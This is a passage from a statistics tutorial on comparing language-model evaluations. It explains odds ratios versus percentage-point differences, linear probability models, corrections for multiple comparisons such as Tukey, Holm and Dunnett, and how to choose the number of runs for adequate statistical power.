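It arises because the relation between the two models' success rates is curved. If Model A's rate on a task is p, an odds ratio of 9/4 puts Model B's rate at 2.25p/(1 + 1.25p). On a task where Model A succeeds 43.3% of the time, Model B would succeed 63.2% of the time. But in the example, 43.3% is the average of Model A's rates on three tasks, which are 10%, 40% and 80%. Model B's rates on those tasks average only 56.7%, because the average of several points on a curve that bends downwards lies below the curve.

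In an extreme example from *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020), the starting log-odds range evenly from −10 to 10 and the odds ratio is 10 throughout. The pooled odds ratio is only about 1.6, because most of the starting rates are so close to 0% or 100% that a tenfold change in the odds barely moves them.

*On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2016) derives weights that combine each group's percentage-point difference into the correct overall difference, and shows that no such general weights exist for odds ratios. The overall odds ratio can even fall outside the range of the group odds ratios (*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, 2023), as 1.71 does here.

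### Comparing results from different task sets

The effect of pooling depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Here are three possible sets of three tasks, all with an odds ratio of 9/4 on every task:

| Model A's success rates | Pooled odds ratio | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 40% | 2.25 | 20.0 points |
| 10%, 40%, 80% | 1.71 | 13.3 points |
| 1%, 40%, 99% | 1.34 | 7.3 points |

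Apart from noise, a study that includes task effects would report an odds ratio of 2.25 for all three sets, while one that omits them would report the pooled figures. Readers comparing the two could wrongly conclude that the results conflict. Adjusting only for broad categories such as "maths" and "coding" doesn't solve the problem, because tasks within a category still differ in difficulty.

Norton and Dowd simulated 10,000 observations and added to the model two variables that helped predict the outcome but were unrelated to the variable of interest. That variable's odds ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.29, while its average effect barely changed, from 4.8 to 4.6 percentage points. They conclude that "there is no single odds ratio" and that researchers shouldn't compare odds ratios across different samples or different sets of variables.

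Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, think this worry is usually misplaced. Part of it assumes that success or failure is a crude measurement of a hidden continuous quantity, which they say matters only to researchers who want to study that quantity. On the rest of the worry, they say that effects naturally differ between groups and can be compared as long as each estimate is correct for its own group.

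Kuha and Mills's position seems more accurate for language model evaluations, provided that both studies include task effects. Converting the estimates to percentage points wouldn't make the studies comparable. In the table, the average gap falls from 20 points to 7 even though the odds ratio on each task stays the same. Norton and Dowd's simulation used the same population throughout, so it can't show that gaps in points stay the same across benchmarks. The safest comparison uses tasks that both studies share, which is a good reason to publish the success count for every cell.

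Conditional logistic regression does not estimate task effects, so it cannot provide the success rates needed to calculate a gap in percentage points. With few runs per task, switching software does not fully solve the problem. *Identification and Estimation of Average Causal Effects in Fixed Effects Logit Models* (2021) shows that, without assumptions about how task effects are distributed, the data generally determine the average effect only to within a range.

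### Interactions that depend on the scale

Whether a prompt helps one model more than another (an interaction) can depend on the scale. Suppose a longer prompt raises a strong model from 80% to 90%, and consider three possible results for a weaker one:

| Weaker model | Its gain in points | Strong model's gain in points | Weaker model's odds ratio | Strong model's odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
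| 40% to 60% | 20 | 10 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 40% to 50% | 10 | 10 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 40% to 55% | 15 | 10 | 1.83 | 2.25 |

The top row shows an interaction in percentage points but not in log-odds. The stronger model starts at 80%, so it can't gain 20 points without reaching 100%. The middle row shows an interaction only in log-odds. In the bottom row, the prompt helps the weaker model more in points but the stronger model more in odds, so two analysts with the same data could report opposite conclusions about which model benefits more.

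A test of the interaction term in a logistic regression therefore tests for an interaction only on the log-odds scale. Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd showed that this term may even have a different sign from the interaction in probability, according to *Consumer response to media information*, a study of warnings about grapefruit and medicines. Long and Mustillo (2018), in *Using predictions to compare groups in regression models for binary outcomes*, recommend comparing groups by their predicted probabilities instead.

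The same caution applies to a finding of no interaction. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* found none between method and item difficulty, with p-values from 0.69 to 0.97, but a constant odds ratio still means smaller percentage-point gains on items that a language model almost always or almost never solves. Percentage-point gains are the ones to weigh against the cost of extra model calls.

### The case for a linear model

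If the goal is a number in points, why not fit the regression in points from the start? The *linear probability model* does this:

p = intercept + model effect + task effect

The analyst can avoid converting from log-odds by coding each run as 0 or 1 and fitting an ordinary linear regression. In the worked example, this gives an effect for Model B of 13.3 points, with a standard error of 10.8. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) used this regression with effects for each language model and item, and found that requiring an answer in Spanish or Chinese instead of English lowered the success rate by 10.8 and 11.3 points, respectively. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026), a mobility study, also used a linear model first, with a logistic regression as a check.

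The linear model can also include tasks that every model always solves. If both models had solved Task 3 ten times out of ten, the logistic regression would have needed an infinite task effect, and analysts often drop such tasks. The average gap would then be 15 points over the remaining two tasks, compared with 10 over all three. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety benchmark, had this problem with models instead of tasks. Its logistic regression left out three models with no harmful outcomes and kept 27. An average gap over those 27 would overstate the effect across all 30.

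But the linear model assumes that Model B leads by the same number of points on every task, which can't be true when success rates are close to 0% or 100%. In that variant of the example, it predicts that Model B solves Task 3 105% of the time. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, describes such impossible values as a more serious flaw than variance that changes with the success rate, which robust standard errors can handle.

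Economists disagree about how much it matters that a linear model can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Horrace and Oaxaca (2006) showed that linear estimates can be biased when the underlying line runs outside this range, and researchers now often defend a linear model by counting how many of its predictions stay inside. Chen, Martin and Wooldridge (2023) reply in *Another Look at the Linear Probability Model and Nonlinear Index Models* that this check is neither necessary nor sufficient. Horrace and Oaxaca judged the estimates against the slope of the underlying line, but most researchers want the average effect on the probability. A linear model can get that effect right even when some of its predictions are impossible.

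Chen and colleagues' simulations support the linear model a little less than their summary suggests. They judge that it did essentially as well as the logit in a simulation where about 12% of the linear predictions fell outside the limits. That is true for the continuous variable, but the linear model was less accurate for the yes-or-no variable, the kind that represents a choice between two models or prompts. The true average effect of that variable was −44.1 points, while the logit averaged −43.9 and the linear model −47.7. In their reanalysis of mortgage decisions, the linear model's estimate of the effect of race was notably smaller than the logit's and only marginally significant.

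Little of this affects the average gap in a planned evaluation with equal runs in every cell, because the linear and logistic regressions both reproduce the raw difference between the models. Battey, Cox and Jackson (2019), in *On the linear in probability model for binary data*, also see merit in the linear model's more direct interpretation, although Cox did much to establish logistic regression. The logit is better for predicting single tasks or when tasks range from very easy to very hard. With unequal runs, the linear model gives the most weight to tasks that both models ran many times. In the example with 40 runs in two of the cells, it estimates 12.4 points instead of 13.3.

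### What to report

A report of the worked example could read: "Model A solved 43.3% of its runs and Model B 56.7%. The average difference over the three tasks was 13.3 percentage points (95% interval −7 to 34). The within-task odds ratio was 2.25 (95% interval 0.63 to 8.1)." The report should also state that the regression included an effect for each task, since the odds ratio has no clear meaning without that information.

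The success rates belong beside the difference in points because, as Norton and colleagues note, a one-point change may seem small from a baseline of 80% and large from a baseline of 2%. The log-odds interval and the interval in points can occasionally differ on whether they include zero, because each relies on a different approximation. Analysts should therefore choose the test before seeing the results. The likelihood-ratio test is a sensible default, and the interval in points shows how large the difference might be.

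## How should the test change when many models or prompts are compared?

When two models are equally good, a test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference between them one time in twenty. Comparing more models creates more chances for such a false positive, because k models form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten models. The probability of at least one false positive in a set of comparisons, called a *family*, is the *family-wise error rate*.

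If m tests were independent, the family-wise error rate would be 1 − 0.95^m. Pairwise tests overlap, however. If Model A has a lucky set of runs, it looks too good in every comparison that includes it, so false positives tend to come together and the chance of having at least one is lower:

| Models | Pairs | Family-wise error rate if tests were independent | Actual family-wise error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
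| 2 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 14% | 12% |
| 4 | 6 | 26% | 20% |
| 6 | 15 | 54% | 37% |
| 10 | 45 | 90% | 63% |

The last column assumes that the models are all equally good and that the evaluation measures each one equally precisely.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation consistent with the table. The simulation generated 2,000 evaluations of four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Uncorrected tests found at least one false difference in 19.2% of the evaluations, compared with 4.2% for tests using Bonferroni's correction (explained below).

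### Tukey's correction

The largest difference among k estimates is their *range*, the highest minus the lowest. If the range is no larger than chance would produce, neither is any other difference. In 1953 the statistician John Tukey therefore proposed calculating how large the range gets by chance and using that as the threshold for every pair.

Suppose that k models are equally good and that each estimate has the same standard error, s. Measure the estimates in units of s. For the range to be at most r, some model must have the lowest estimate, z, and the other k − 1 estimates must lie between z and z + r. Any of the k models could be the lowest, so

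P(range ≤ r) = k ∫ φ(z) [Φ(z + r) − Φ(z)]^(k−1) dz,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below a given point.

In practice s is an estimate, and the range divided by s is called the *studentized range*. Its distribution depends on how precisely the data determine s, which statisticians express as degrees of freedom. In a binomial regression the success rates determine the variance, so analysts use the values for infinite degrees of freedom. A table from the University of Washington gives the values that the studentized range exceeds 5% of the time: 3.31 for three groups, 4.03 for six and 4.47 for ten.

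The difference between two models has a standard error of √2 times s, so dividing the table's values by √2 gives z thresholds of 2.34 for three groups, 2.85 for six and 3.16 for ten. For two groups, the threshold is 2.77/√2 = 1.96, the ordinary value, so an evaluation that compares only two models, or only two prompts, needs no correction.

### A third model in the worked example

Suppose Model C joins the worked example and solves the three tasks 4, 7 and 9 times out of ten. Its total is 20 of 30, against 13 for Model A and 17 for Model B. The regression now gives three comparisons:

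| | Odds ratio | z | Uncorrected p | Tukey | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to A | 3.88 | 2.08 | 0.038 | 0.095 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| B to A | 2.15 | 1.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C to B | 1.80 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The last three columns hold *adjusted p-values*. Each is the lowest family-wise error rate at which the comparison would count as significant, so readers can still compare it with 0.05. Model C's lead over Model A passes the ordinary threshold of 1.96 but not Tukey's 2.34. (Model B's odds ratio against Model A was 2.25 before. It has moved because Model C's results also affect the estimates of how hard the tasks are.)

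In R, the emmeans package makes these comparisons from the fitted regression:

`emmeans(fit, pairwise ~ model)`

The command averages each model's predicted log-odds over the tasks, weighting every task equally. It prints the difference for each pair of models with its standard error, z-value and Tukey-adjusted p-value. Adding `type = "response"` turns the differences into odds ratios. The degrees-of-freedom column shows `Inf` because the tests use the normal distribution.

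### Why Tukey's correction is approximate here

Tukey's derivation assumes independent estimates with equal standard errors. In a logistic regression, the standard error of a model's effect depends on its success rates and number of runs, and all the model effects rely on the same estimated task effects. Hayter (1984), in *A Proof of the Conjecture that the Tukey-Kramer Multiple Comparisons Procedure is Conservative*, showed that the usual extension of Tukey's method to unequal sample sizes keeps the chance of any false positive at or below the chosen level. That proof applies to normally distributed data, but log-odds estimates are only approximately normal.

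Hothorn, Bretz and Westfall (2008), in *Simultaneous Inference in General Parametric Models*, replace the table with a calculation for the data at hand. A fitted regression supplies the standard errors of its effects and the correlations between them. With enough data, the z-values for all the pairs approximately follow a multivariate normal distribution, which describes several correlated normal quantities together. The software looks for the threshold c that satisfies

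P(all |z| ≤ c) = 0.95

if the models are equally good. The same calculation works for any set of comparisons, including each model against one baseline.

In the worked example, the standard errors of the three differences are 0.63, 0.65 and 0.63. The comparisons of B and C with A have a correlation of 0.51, close to the 0.50 implied by Tukey's assumptions, so the threshold is still about 2.34. It can differ more from Tukey's when the models have widely different success rates or numbers of runs.

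Adding `adjust = "mvt"` to the emmeans command applies this method. The package's manual page *Summaries, predictions, intervals, and tests for emmGrid* calls it "always the correct one-step adjustment" but warns that it can be slow for large families. The software estimates the probabilities by random simulation, so the p-values change slightly between runs unless the analyst fixes the random seed.

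Both methods assume the standard errors are correct. In one of Hothorn and colleagues' examples, which compares gene activity in three groups of people, the adjusted p-value for one pair was 0.06 with the usual standard errors and 0.02 with standard errors that allow the variance to differ between groups.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Dunnett

*Bonferroni's correction* multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, m. The probability that at least one of m things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so the correction works however the tests are related. For all pairs it is a little stricter than Tukey's, because it ignores the overlap between them. *Dunnett's test* compares each model with one baseline, which means k − 1 comparisons instead of k(k − 1)/2. These are the thresholds for z:

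| Models | Tukey, all pairs | Bonferroni, all pairs | Dunnett, one baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.34 | 2.39 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 2.85 | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.26 | 2.69 |

Dunnett's test is suited to checking which new prompts beat the current one, or which models differ from a reference model. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used it after asking language models yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the baseline, and the test found no evidence that four other models differed from it. In R the command is `emmeans(fit, trt.vs.ctrl ~ model)`. The evaluator must choose the baseline before seeing the results, because picking the top scorer afterwards amounts to searching through all the pairs.

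*Holm's method* can detect more real effects than Bonferroni's while keeping the same 5% limit on the chance of any false positive. The analyst sorts the p-values from m comparisons and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Every comparison that passes Bonferroni's test also passes Holm's. Both methods work for any set of tests, such as three comparisons between models and two between prompts.

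Holm's method can give several comparisons the same adjusted p-value, which can look odd. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, ranked nine models and applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs. Three of the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking were not significant, and all three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065. The method never gives a comparison a lower adjusted value than one with a smaller raw p-value. If the calculation would produce a lower value, the method raises it to match the earlier one. This also explains the repeated 0.45 in the worked example.

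Holm's method has no simple matching confidence intervals, but Tukey's does. Each interval is the difference plus or minus the threshold times the difference's standard error, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain their true differences. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared corrections in simulated evaluations with 3 to 20 groups. For intervals from fewer than 100 test items, it recommends Šidák's correction, which is similar to Bonferroni's and tests each of m comparisons at the level 1 − 0.95^(1/m). For 15 pairs, this gives a threshold of 2.93.

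### The false discovery rate

A team screening fifty prompts may tolerate a few false positives if most of its significant results are real. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the comparisons that the analyst calls significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method keeps this rate below a chosen level, usually 5%. The analyst again sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one at or below 0.05 × (its position)/m, and calls that comparison and all those before it significant.

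With 40 significant results, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a 5% false discovery rate allows about two false ones on average, whereas a family-wise correction at the 5% level limits the chance of even one to 5%. The procedure is therefore a good way to decide which prompts deserve a second test, but a poor choice for a leaderboard whose readers may quote any single comparison. Its standard proof covers independent tests and tests with a certain kind of positive dependence, a condition that comparisons between all pairs don't quite meet.

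*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of the interfaces through which AI agents use tools, treated its seven main comparisons as one family and corrected them with Holm's method. It used Benjamini–Hochberg for secondary comparisons within single models.

### Omnibus tests

An *omnibus test* checks whether any of the models differ. For the three models in the worked example, the likelihood-ratio test gives p = 0.10 (a drop in deviance of 4.67 on two degrees of freedom).

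In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, an omnibus test gave a false positive 5.2% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Mandujano Reyes, like Kuhn, recommends running an omnibus test before making any claim about a pair. A common sequence is an omnibus test followed by Tukey's correction. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) used this sequence to compare accuracy in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish.

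Pairwise tests still need the correction after a significant omnibus test. Suppose three of four models are equally good and the fourth is far worse. The omnibus test will almost certainly be significant because of the fourth model. If the analyst then tests every pair against a cutoff of 1.96, there is still a 12% chance of finding a false difference among the three equal models.

Tukey's method doesn't need an omnibus test first, because it controls the family-wise error rate by itself. The two tests can also give different results. The emmeans FAQ explains that a significant omnibus test implies only that some combination of the effects differs from zero. That combination might be the average of two models against the average of three others, with no single pair differing significantly. An omnibus test is most useful when the question is about the whole group, such as whether prompt wording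 matters at all.

### Six models on MMLU-Pro

Mandujano Reyes also tried the corrections on real data, the published answers of six small open models to 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. The models were deliberately chosen to have similar accuracy, ranging from 23.8% to 29.1% for the best, Mistral-7B-v0.1.

Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, but only three did after Bonferroni's or Holm's correction. Mistral-7B-v0.1's 3.8-point lead over Yi-6B stayed significant, but its 3.7-point lead over Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, which had a raw p-value of 0.009, did not. Judging by the published p-values, all five differences would have stayed significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method.

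A second analysis, which treated questions and subjects as random effects, gave the lead over Yi-6B a z-value of 2.93, above Tukey's threshold of 2.85 but just below Bonferroni's 2.94. An evaluator could therefore find the lead significant or not significant by choosing the correction after seeing the data. Mandujano Reyes also warns against applying one correction on top of another, an error in an earlier version of the study's code. Bonferroni's correction applies to the raw p-values, not to values that Tukey's method has already adjusted.

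The study fits linear models to right-or-wrong scores, which Mandujano Reyes calls an approximation. The approximation is probably good here, because the variance p(1 − p) barely changes between success rates of 24% and 29%. As a check, the study reports that the Friedman test, which compares ranks instead of scores, agrees with the linear omnibus test. But for right-or-wrong scores, the Friedman statistic is a rearrangement of the linear one, so the two tests could hardly disagree. A logistic regression would have been a better check.

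### Tukey's correction in a study of linguistic analysis

Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes applied Tukey's correction to logistic regressions in *Large linguistic models* (2023, since revised to include newer models). They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1 to analyse language as a linguist would, for example by drawing the structure of a sentence. Each kind of task had 30 items, and three linguistics students marked every answer right or wrong. The regressions treated items and markers as random effects.

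When asked to draw both readings of an ambiguous sentence, o1 succeeded on 63% of the items, and no other model succeeded on more than 33%. But o1's lead over GPT-4 had a z-value of 2.55, just short of Tukey's threshold of 2.57 for four models. The correction raised the p-value from about 0.011 to 0.053. A single test of o1 against the average of the other three models gave p = 0.007. This test is closer than the comparison with GPT-4 to the paper's main claim, that o1 differs from the other models.

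In another task, the models had to show how words move within a sentence. Beguš and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 significantly outperformed the average of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (p = 0.004). When it was compared with each model separately, using Tukey's correction, the p-values were 0.07 and 0.10. By majority vote of the markers, Llama 3.1 solved 8 of the 30 items and the other two models solved 6 each, which is very weak evidence of a difference. The regression for this task had no term for a model doing unusually well or badly on a particular item, so it probably treated the three marks for each answer as three nearly independent results. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix this problem.

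In a third task, naming the type of recursion in a sentence, Llama 3.1's log-odds estimate has a standard error of 1,897, a typical sign of a cell with no failures. Its adjusted p-values are all 1.0000, but they don't measure how well the model performed.

### Which comparisons belong to the family?

Beguš and colleagues made 48 pairwise comparisons, covering four models on eight subtasks, but corrected only for the six pairs within each subtask. If the models were equally good and the subtasks independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. Most of o1's leads are large enough to survive a correction for all 48 comparisons, but some of the smaller differences between the other models are not.

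A sensible rule is to include in a family every comparison that could have led to the same claim, though no formula sets the family's size. If researchers will claim that "a longer prompt helps" when any of ten models improves, all ten tests belong in one family. If they ask separate questions about coding and chess, and readers will use the answers separately, two families are reasonable. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) used one family for each outcome across its seven models.

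The correction should also cover comparisons that the evaluator made but didn't report. *evalci* corrected for all 36 pairs of its nine models, even though its table shows only the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead defined two families of comparisons before looking at the p-values, one for neighbouring ranks and one for all pairs. The smaller family is defensible if the only claims are about neighbours. Neighbours have the smallest gaps on the leaderboard, so selecting them doesn't favour false positives the way selecting the largest gap does. A claim about the whole ranking requires correcting for all 36 pairs.

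Software can define the family without the analyst noticing. Suppose a regression allows the difference between two prompts to vary across ten models. The command `emmeans(fit, pairwise ~ condition | model)` prints ten tables with one comparison each. emmeans corrects each table separately, so with one comparison per table it applies no correction, even though the ten tests together have a 40% chance of a false positive. To put them in one family, the analyst can store the result of `emmeans(fit, ~ condition | model)` as `e` and run `summary(pairs(e), by = NULL, adjust = "holm")`. If the regression has no interaction, it has only one prompt effect to test, so the problem doesn't arise.

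Analysts should also label unplanned tests as exploratory. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* does this for its tests of whether a method's effect depends on the language model. It found such a dependence in the chess task (p = 0.002), which should therefore be confirmed with new data.

### Do corrections cost too much?

Corrections make real differences harder to detect, which is a common objection to them. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if it exists. Suppose a single uncorrected test has 80% power to detect a given difference between two models. If those two are among six models being compared, the power falls to 48% with Tukey's correction and 45% with Bonferroni's. Restoring it takes more data. *Resolution Diagnostics* calculates that Bonferroni's correction for 40 pairs roughly doubles the number of test items needed.

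Correction does reduce power, but dropping it because nothing is significant defeats its purpose, and the emmeans FAQ advises against it. Making fewer comparisons is better. With a baseline chosen in advance, Dunnett's test has 61% power in the same six-model case, and one planned comparison keeps the full 80%. Hothorn and colleagues note that stepwise methods, of which Holm's is the simplest, can always improve on methods that use one threshold for every comparison. Many conclusions also don't depend on the correction. In *Resolution Diagnostics*, small gaps were far from significant and large ones had p-values near zero, so every significant gap of more than five points remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

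Tukey's intervals also protect against declaring the worse of two models better. If every interval contains its true difference, any interval that excludes zero is on the correct side of zero. This protection answers a more basic objection, that two different models are never exactly equally good and so a "false positive" in the strict sense can't happen.

How strictly to correct for multiple comparisons depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer choosing among ten prompts that cost the same to run can take the one with the highest score, since little is lost if it is no better than the others. Someone publishing the result as evidence that one style of prompt works better should correct for all the styles tried. Another option is to leave the significance threshold unchanged and use *partial pooling*, which pulls noisy estimates towards their average.

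## How small a difference can a given number of runs detect?

Evaluators usually have to choose the number of runs before they know how far apart the models are. That choice affects the *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest true difference that a test detects with a stated power, usually 80%. For a fixed set of tasks, this difference also depends on how much results on a typical task vary from run to run.

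### The formula

Suppose an evaluation compares two *arms*, such as two models or one model under two prompts. Each arm has N runs in total, spread evenly over the same tasks. Let v be the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single run, over all cells in both arms. The difference between the two success rates has a standard error of √(2v/N).

A test at the 5% level calls the difference significant when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all experiments will produce a smaller estimate and miss it, so the power is only 50%. A normally distributed estimate has an 80% chance of landing above a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

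minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2v/N) ≈ 2.8 × √(2v/N)

In the worked example, v is 0.163 and N is 30, so the standard error is again 10.4 points and the minimum detectable difference is 29 points. Model B's lead of 13.3 points is less than half of that.

It's easy to leave out the 0.84 standard errors that 80% power adds, which makes the minimum detectable difference too small. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives a minimum of 11 points between two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when the analysis ignores that they attempted the same problems. This is 1.96 standard errors, so an experiment would miss a true difference of that size half the time. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 15 points.

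*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller 2024), the Anthropic paper that Kuhn and Couch criticize, derives a more general formula with an extra term for task noise. Removing that term gives the formula above. The term matters a lot when there are many runs per task. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions, and increasing the runs per question from one to ten reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. If the claim concerned only those 198 questions, the term would drop out, and the same increase would reduce the minimum from 11.5 points to 3.6.

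### What is a realistic value of v?

The largest possible v is 0.25, which requires every task to have a success rate of 50%. Real benchmarks have many tasks that a model almost always or almost never solves, so v is lower.

A small pilot can estimate it. With R runs in a cell and an observed success rate of p̂, the estimate for that cell is

R/(R − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂),

and v is the average over the cells. The factor R/(R − 1) corrects for the tendency of a few runs to look more alike than they should. With two runs per cell, the formula becomes very simple: v is half the proportion of cells in which the two runs disagree. If a model's two attempts give different results on 22% of the tasks, v is 0.11. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per problem for estimating this kind of variance.

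Evaluators often estimate noise by running the whole benchmark a few times and looking at the spread of the total scores. This discards most of the information, because five runs give only five totals. *Measuring all the noises* simulated five runs of 100 tasks, each with a 50% success probability. The noise estimate based on totals had about 500 times the variance of the one based on individual tasks.

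For evaluations without a pilot, the same paper offers a rule of thumb. It finds that success probabilities across a benchmark's questions roughly follow a U-shaped beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's overall success rate. This implies that v is half of p(1 − p), or 0.125 for a model that scores 50%. Zhou and colleagues found that an interval from pooled runs was typically 1.96 times too wide for a fixed set of problems, which suggests a lower v, about a quarter of p(1 − p). Most of their models ran at a temperature of only 0.3, and their programming problems were unusually polarized between easy and impossible. A value of v guessed from another benchmark can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is a good reason to run a pilot.

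### From runs to points, and back

The table gives the minimum detectable difference for the worst case and for v = 0.11, a typical value for the coding agents described below.

| Runs per arm (N) | v = 0.25 | v = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points | 19 points |
| 100 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 500 | 8.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 | 2.8 points | 1.9 points |

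A hundred runs per arm may sound like a lot, but they can reliably detect only differences that most people would notice without a test. Rearranging the formula gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference δ, written as a proportion:

N ≈ 15.7 × v/δ²

Detecting a difference of 3 points (δ = 0.03) takes about 4,400 runs per arm if v is 0.25, and about 1,900 if v is 0.11. Because δ is squared, detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more runs.

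Here n is the number of runs in one arm, and confusing it with the total for both arms noticeably changes the minimum detectable difference. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of whether emotional narratives sway language models' decisions, had 20 runs per condition and an approval rate of 35.4%. It reports a minimum detectable difference of 44 percentage points, although its formula gives 42. For the combined data, with n = 14,618, the text gives 2.2 points and a figure caption gives 1.6. The 2.2 figure is right if 14,618 is the total for both arms, and 1.6 is right if each arm had that many runs.

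When the arms have different numbers of runs, N_A and N_B, the standard error is √(v_A/N_A + v_B/N_B), where v_A and v_B are the averages within each arm. If an old model already has a very large number of runs, a new one needs only about half as many as the formula above gives.

The difference δ should be the smallest one that would change a decision. The difference found in a pilot is an unreliable choice, because a small pilot estimates it poorly. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends calculating power for a range of plausible differences and warns against calculating it from an experiment's own result afterward. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* follows this advice and reports the smallest effects its design could detect. These were as large as 35 points for some late additions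 with only three runs on each of 18 tasks.

### Why very easy and very hard tasks don't help

Tasks that no model ever solves have no run noise, so adding them to a benchmark lowers v and therefore the minimum detectable difference. This doesn't improve the benchmark, because those tasks also show no difference between models.

Suppose Model A succeeds in 40% of its runs on each task and Model B succeeds in 60%. Then v is 0.24, and 94 runs per arm are enough to detect the 20-point difference. If half the tasks were instead impossible, the average v would fall to 0.12, and the minimum detectable difference with 94 runs per arm would fall from 20 points to 14. But the actual difference would fall further, from 20 points to 10. Detecting it would take twice as many runs, 188 per arm, because half of them would be on tasks that both models always fail.

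The same thing happens more gradually as a task's success rate p approaches 0% or 100%. For a small log odds ratio β, the gap on the task is about β × p(1 − p), while the standard error is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), so the gap shrinks faster than the standard error. This is why Task 2, with success rates of 40% and 60%, supplied half the information in the worked example.

The smallest detectable odds ratio is more informative for comparing benchmarks or choosing tasks than the smallest detectable difference in percentage points. A benchmark may have a small detectable difference in points just because both models always solve most of its tasks.

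### How many runs does the worked example need?

With ten runs per cell, Model B's log odds ratio was 1.24 standard errors from zero. If the true success rates are the ones in the table, the power is about 24%, so about three in four such experiments would fail to detect Model B's advantage, even though its odds of success are more than twice as high on every task.

The estimate is 1.24 standard errors from zero, and 80% power requires 2.8. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the runs must increase by a factor of (2.8/1.24)², or about 5.1, to about 51 per cell and 306 in total. The calculation in percentage points gives 48 per cell because it uses a different normal approximation.

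### The cost of comparing several models

With Tukey's correction for six models, 2.85 replaces the 1.96 in the formula, and the multiplier becomes 2.85 + 0.84 = 3.69 instead of 2.80. The required number of runs grows with the square of the multiplier:

| Comparisons | Threshold for z | Runs per model, compared with a single test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 models, all pairs (Tukey) | 2.34 | 1.3 times |
| 6 models, one baseline (Dunnett) | 2.51 | 1.4 times |
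| 6 models, all pairs (Tukey) | 2.85 | 1.7 times |
| 6 models, all pairs (Bonferroni) | 2.94 | 1.8 times |
| 10 models, all pairs (Tukey) | 3.16 | 2.0 times |

With six models and v at 0.11, correcting for all 15 pairs raises the number of runs each model needs to detect a 3-point difference between any given pair from about 1,900 to about 3,300. The whole evaluation then takes about 20,000 runs. The number of extra runs per model grows slowly as models are added, however. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compared 37 models, or 666 pairs. With 100 observations per comparison, correcting for all the pairs raised the minimum detectable effect from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.48. Restoring the original sensitivity would take about three times as much data.

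Detecting an interaction can take far more runs than detecting an average effect. Suppose an evaluation has 80% power to detect a prompt's average effect on two models, and we also want to know whether the prompt helps one model more than the other. Each model's gain is estimated from half the runs, and the difference between the gains combines the errors of both, so its standard error is twice that of the average effect. If the gains differ by half the average effect, the true difference is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, and the power is about 10%. Getting back to 80% takes 16 times as many runs, as in the title of the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). The factor is 16 only if the interaction is half the size of the average effect. An interaction as large as the average effect would take four times as many runs to detect.

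### Sixty thousand runs on SWE-Bench-Verified

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the noise between runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, one of the best-known tests of coding agents. It consists of 500 real software issues from GitHub. An agent tries to resolve each issue by changing the code, and automated tests check the result. Most published scores come from one run per task.

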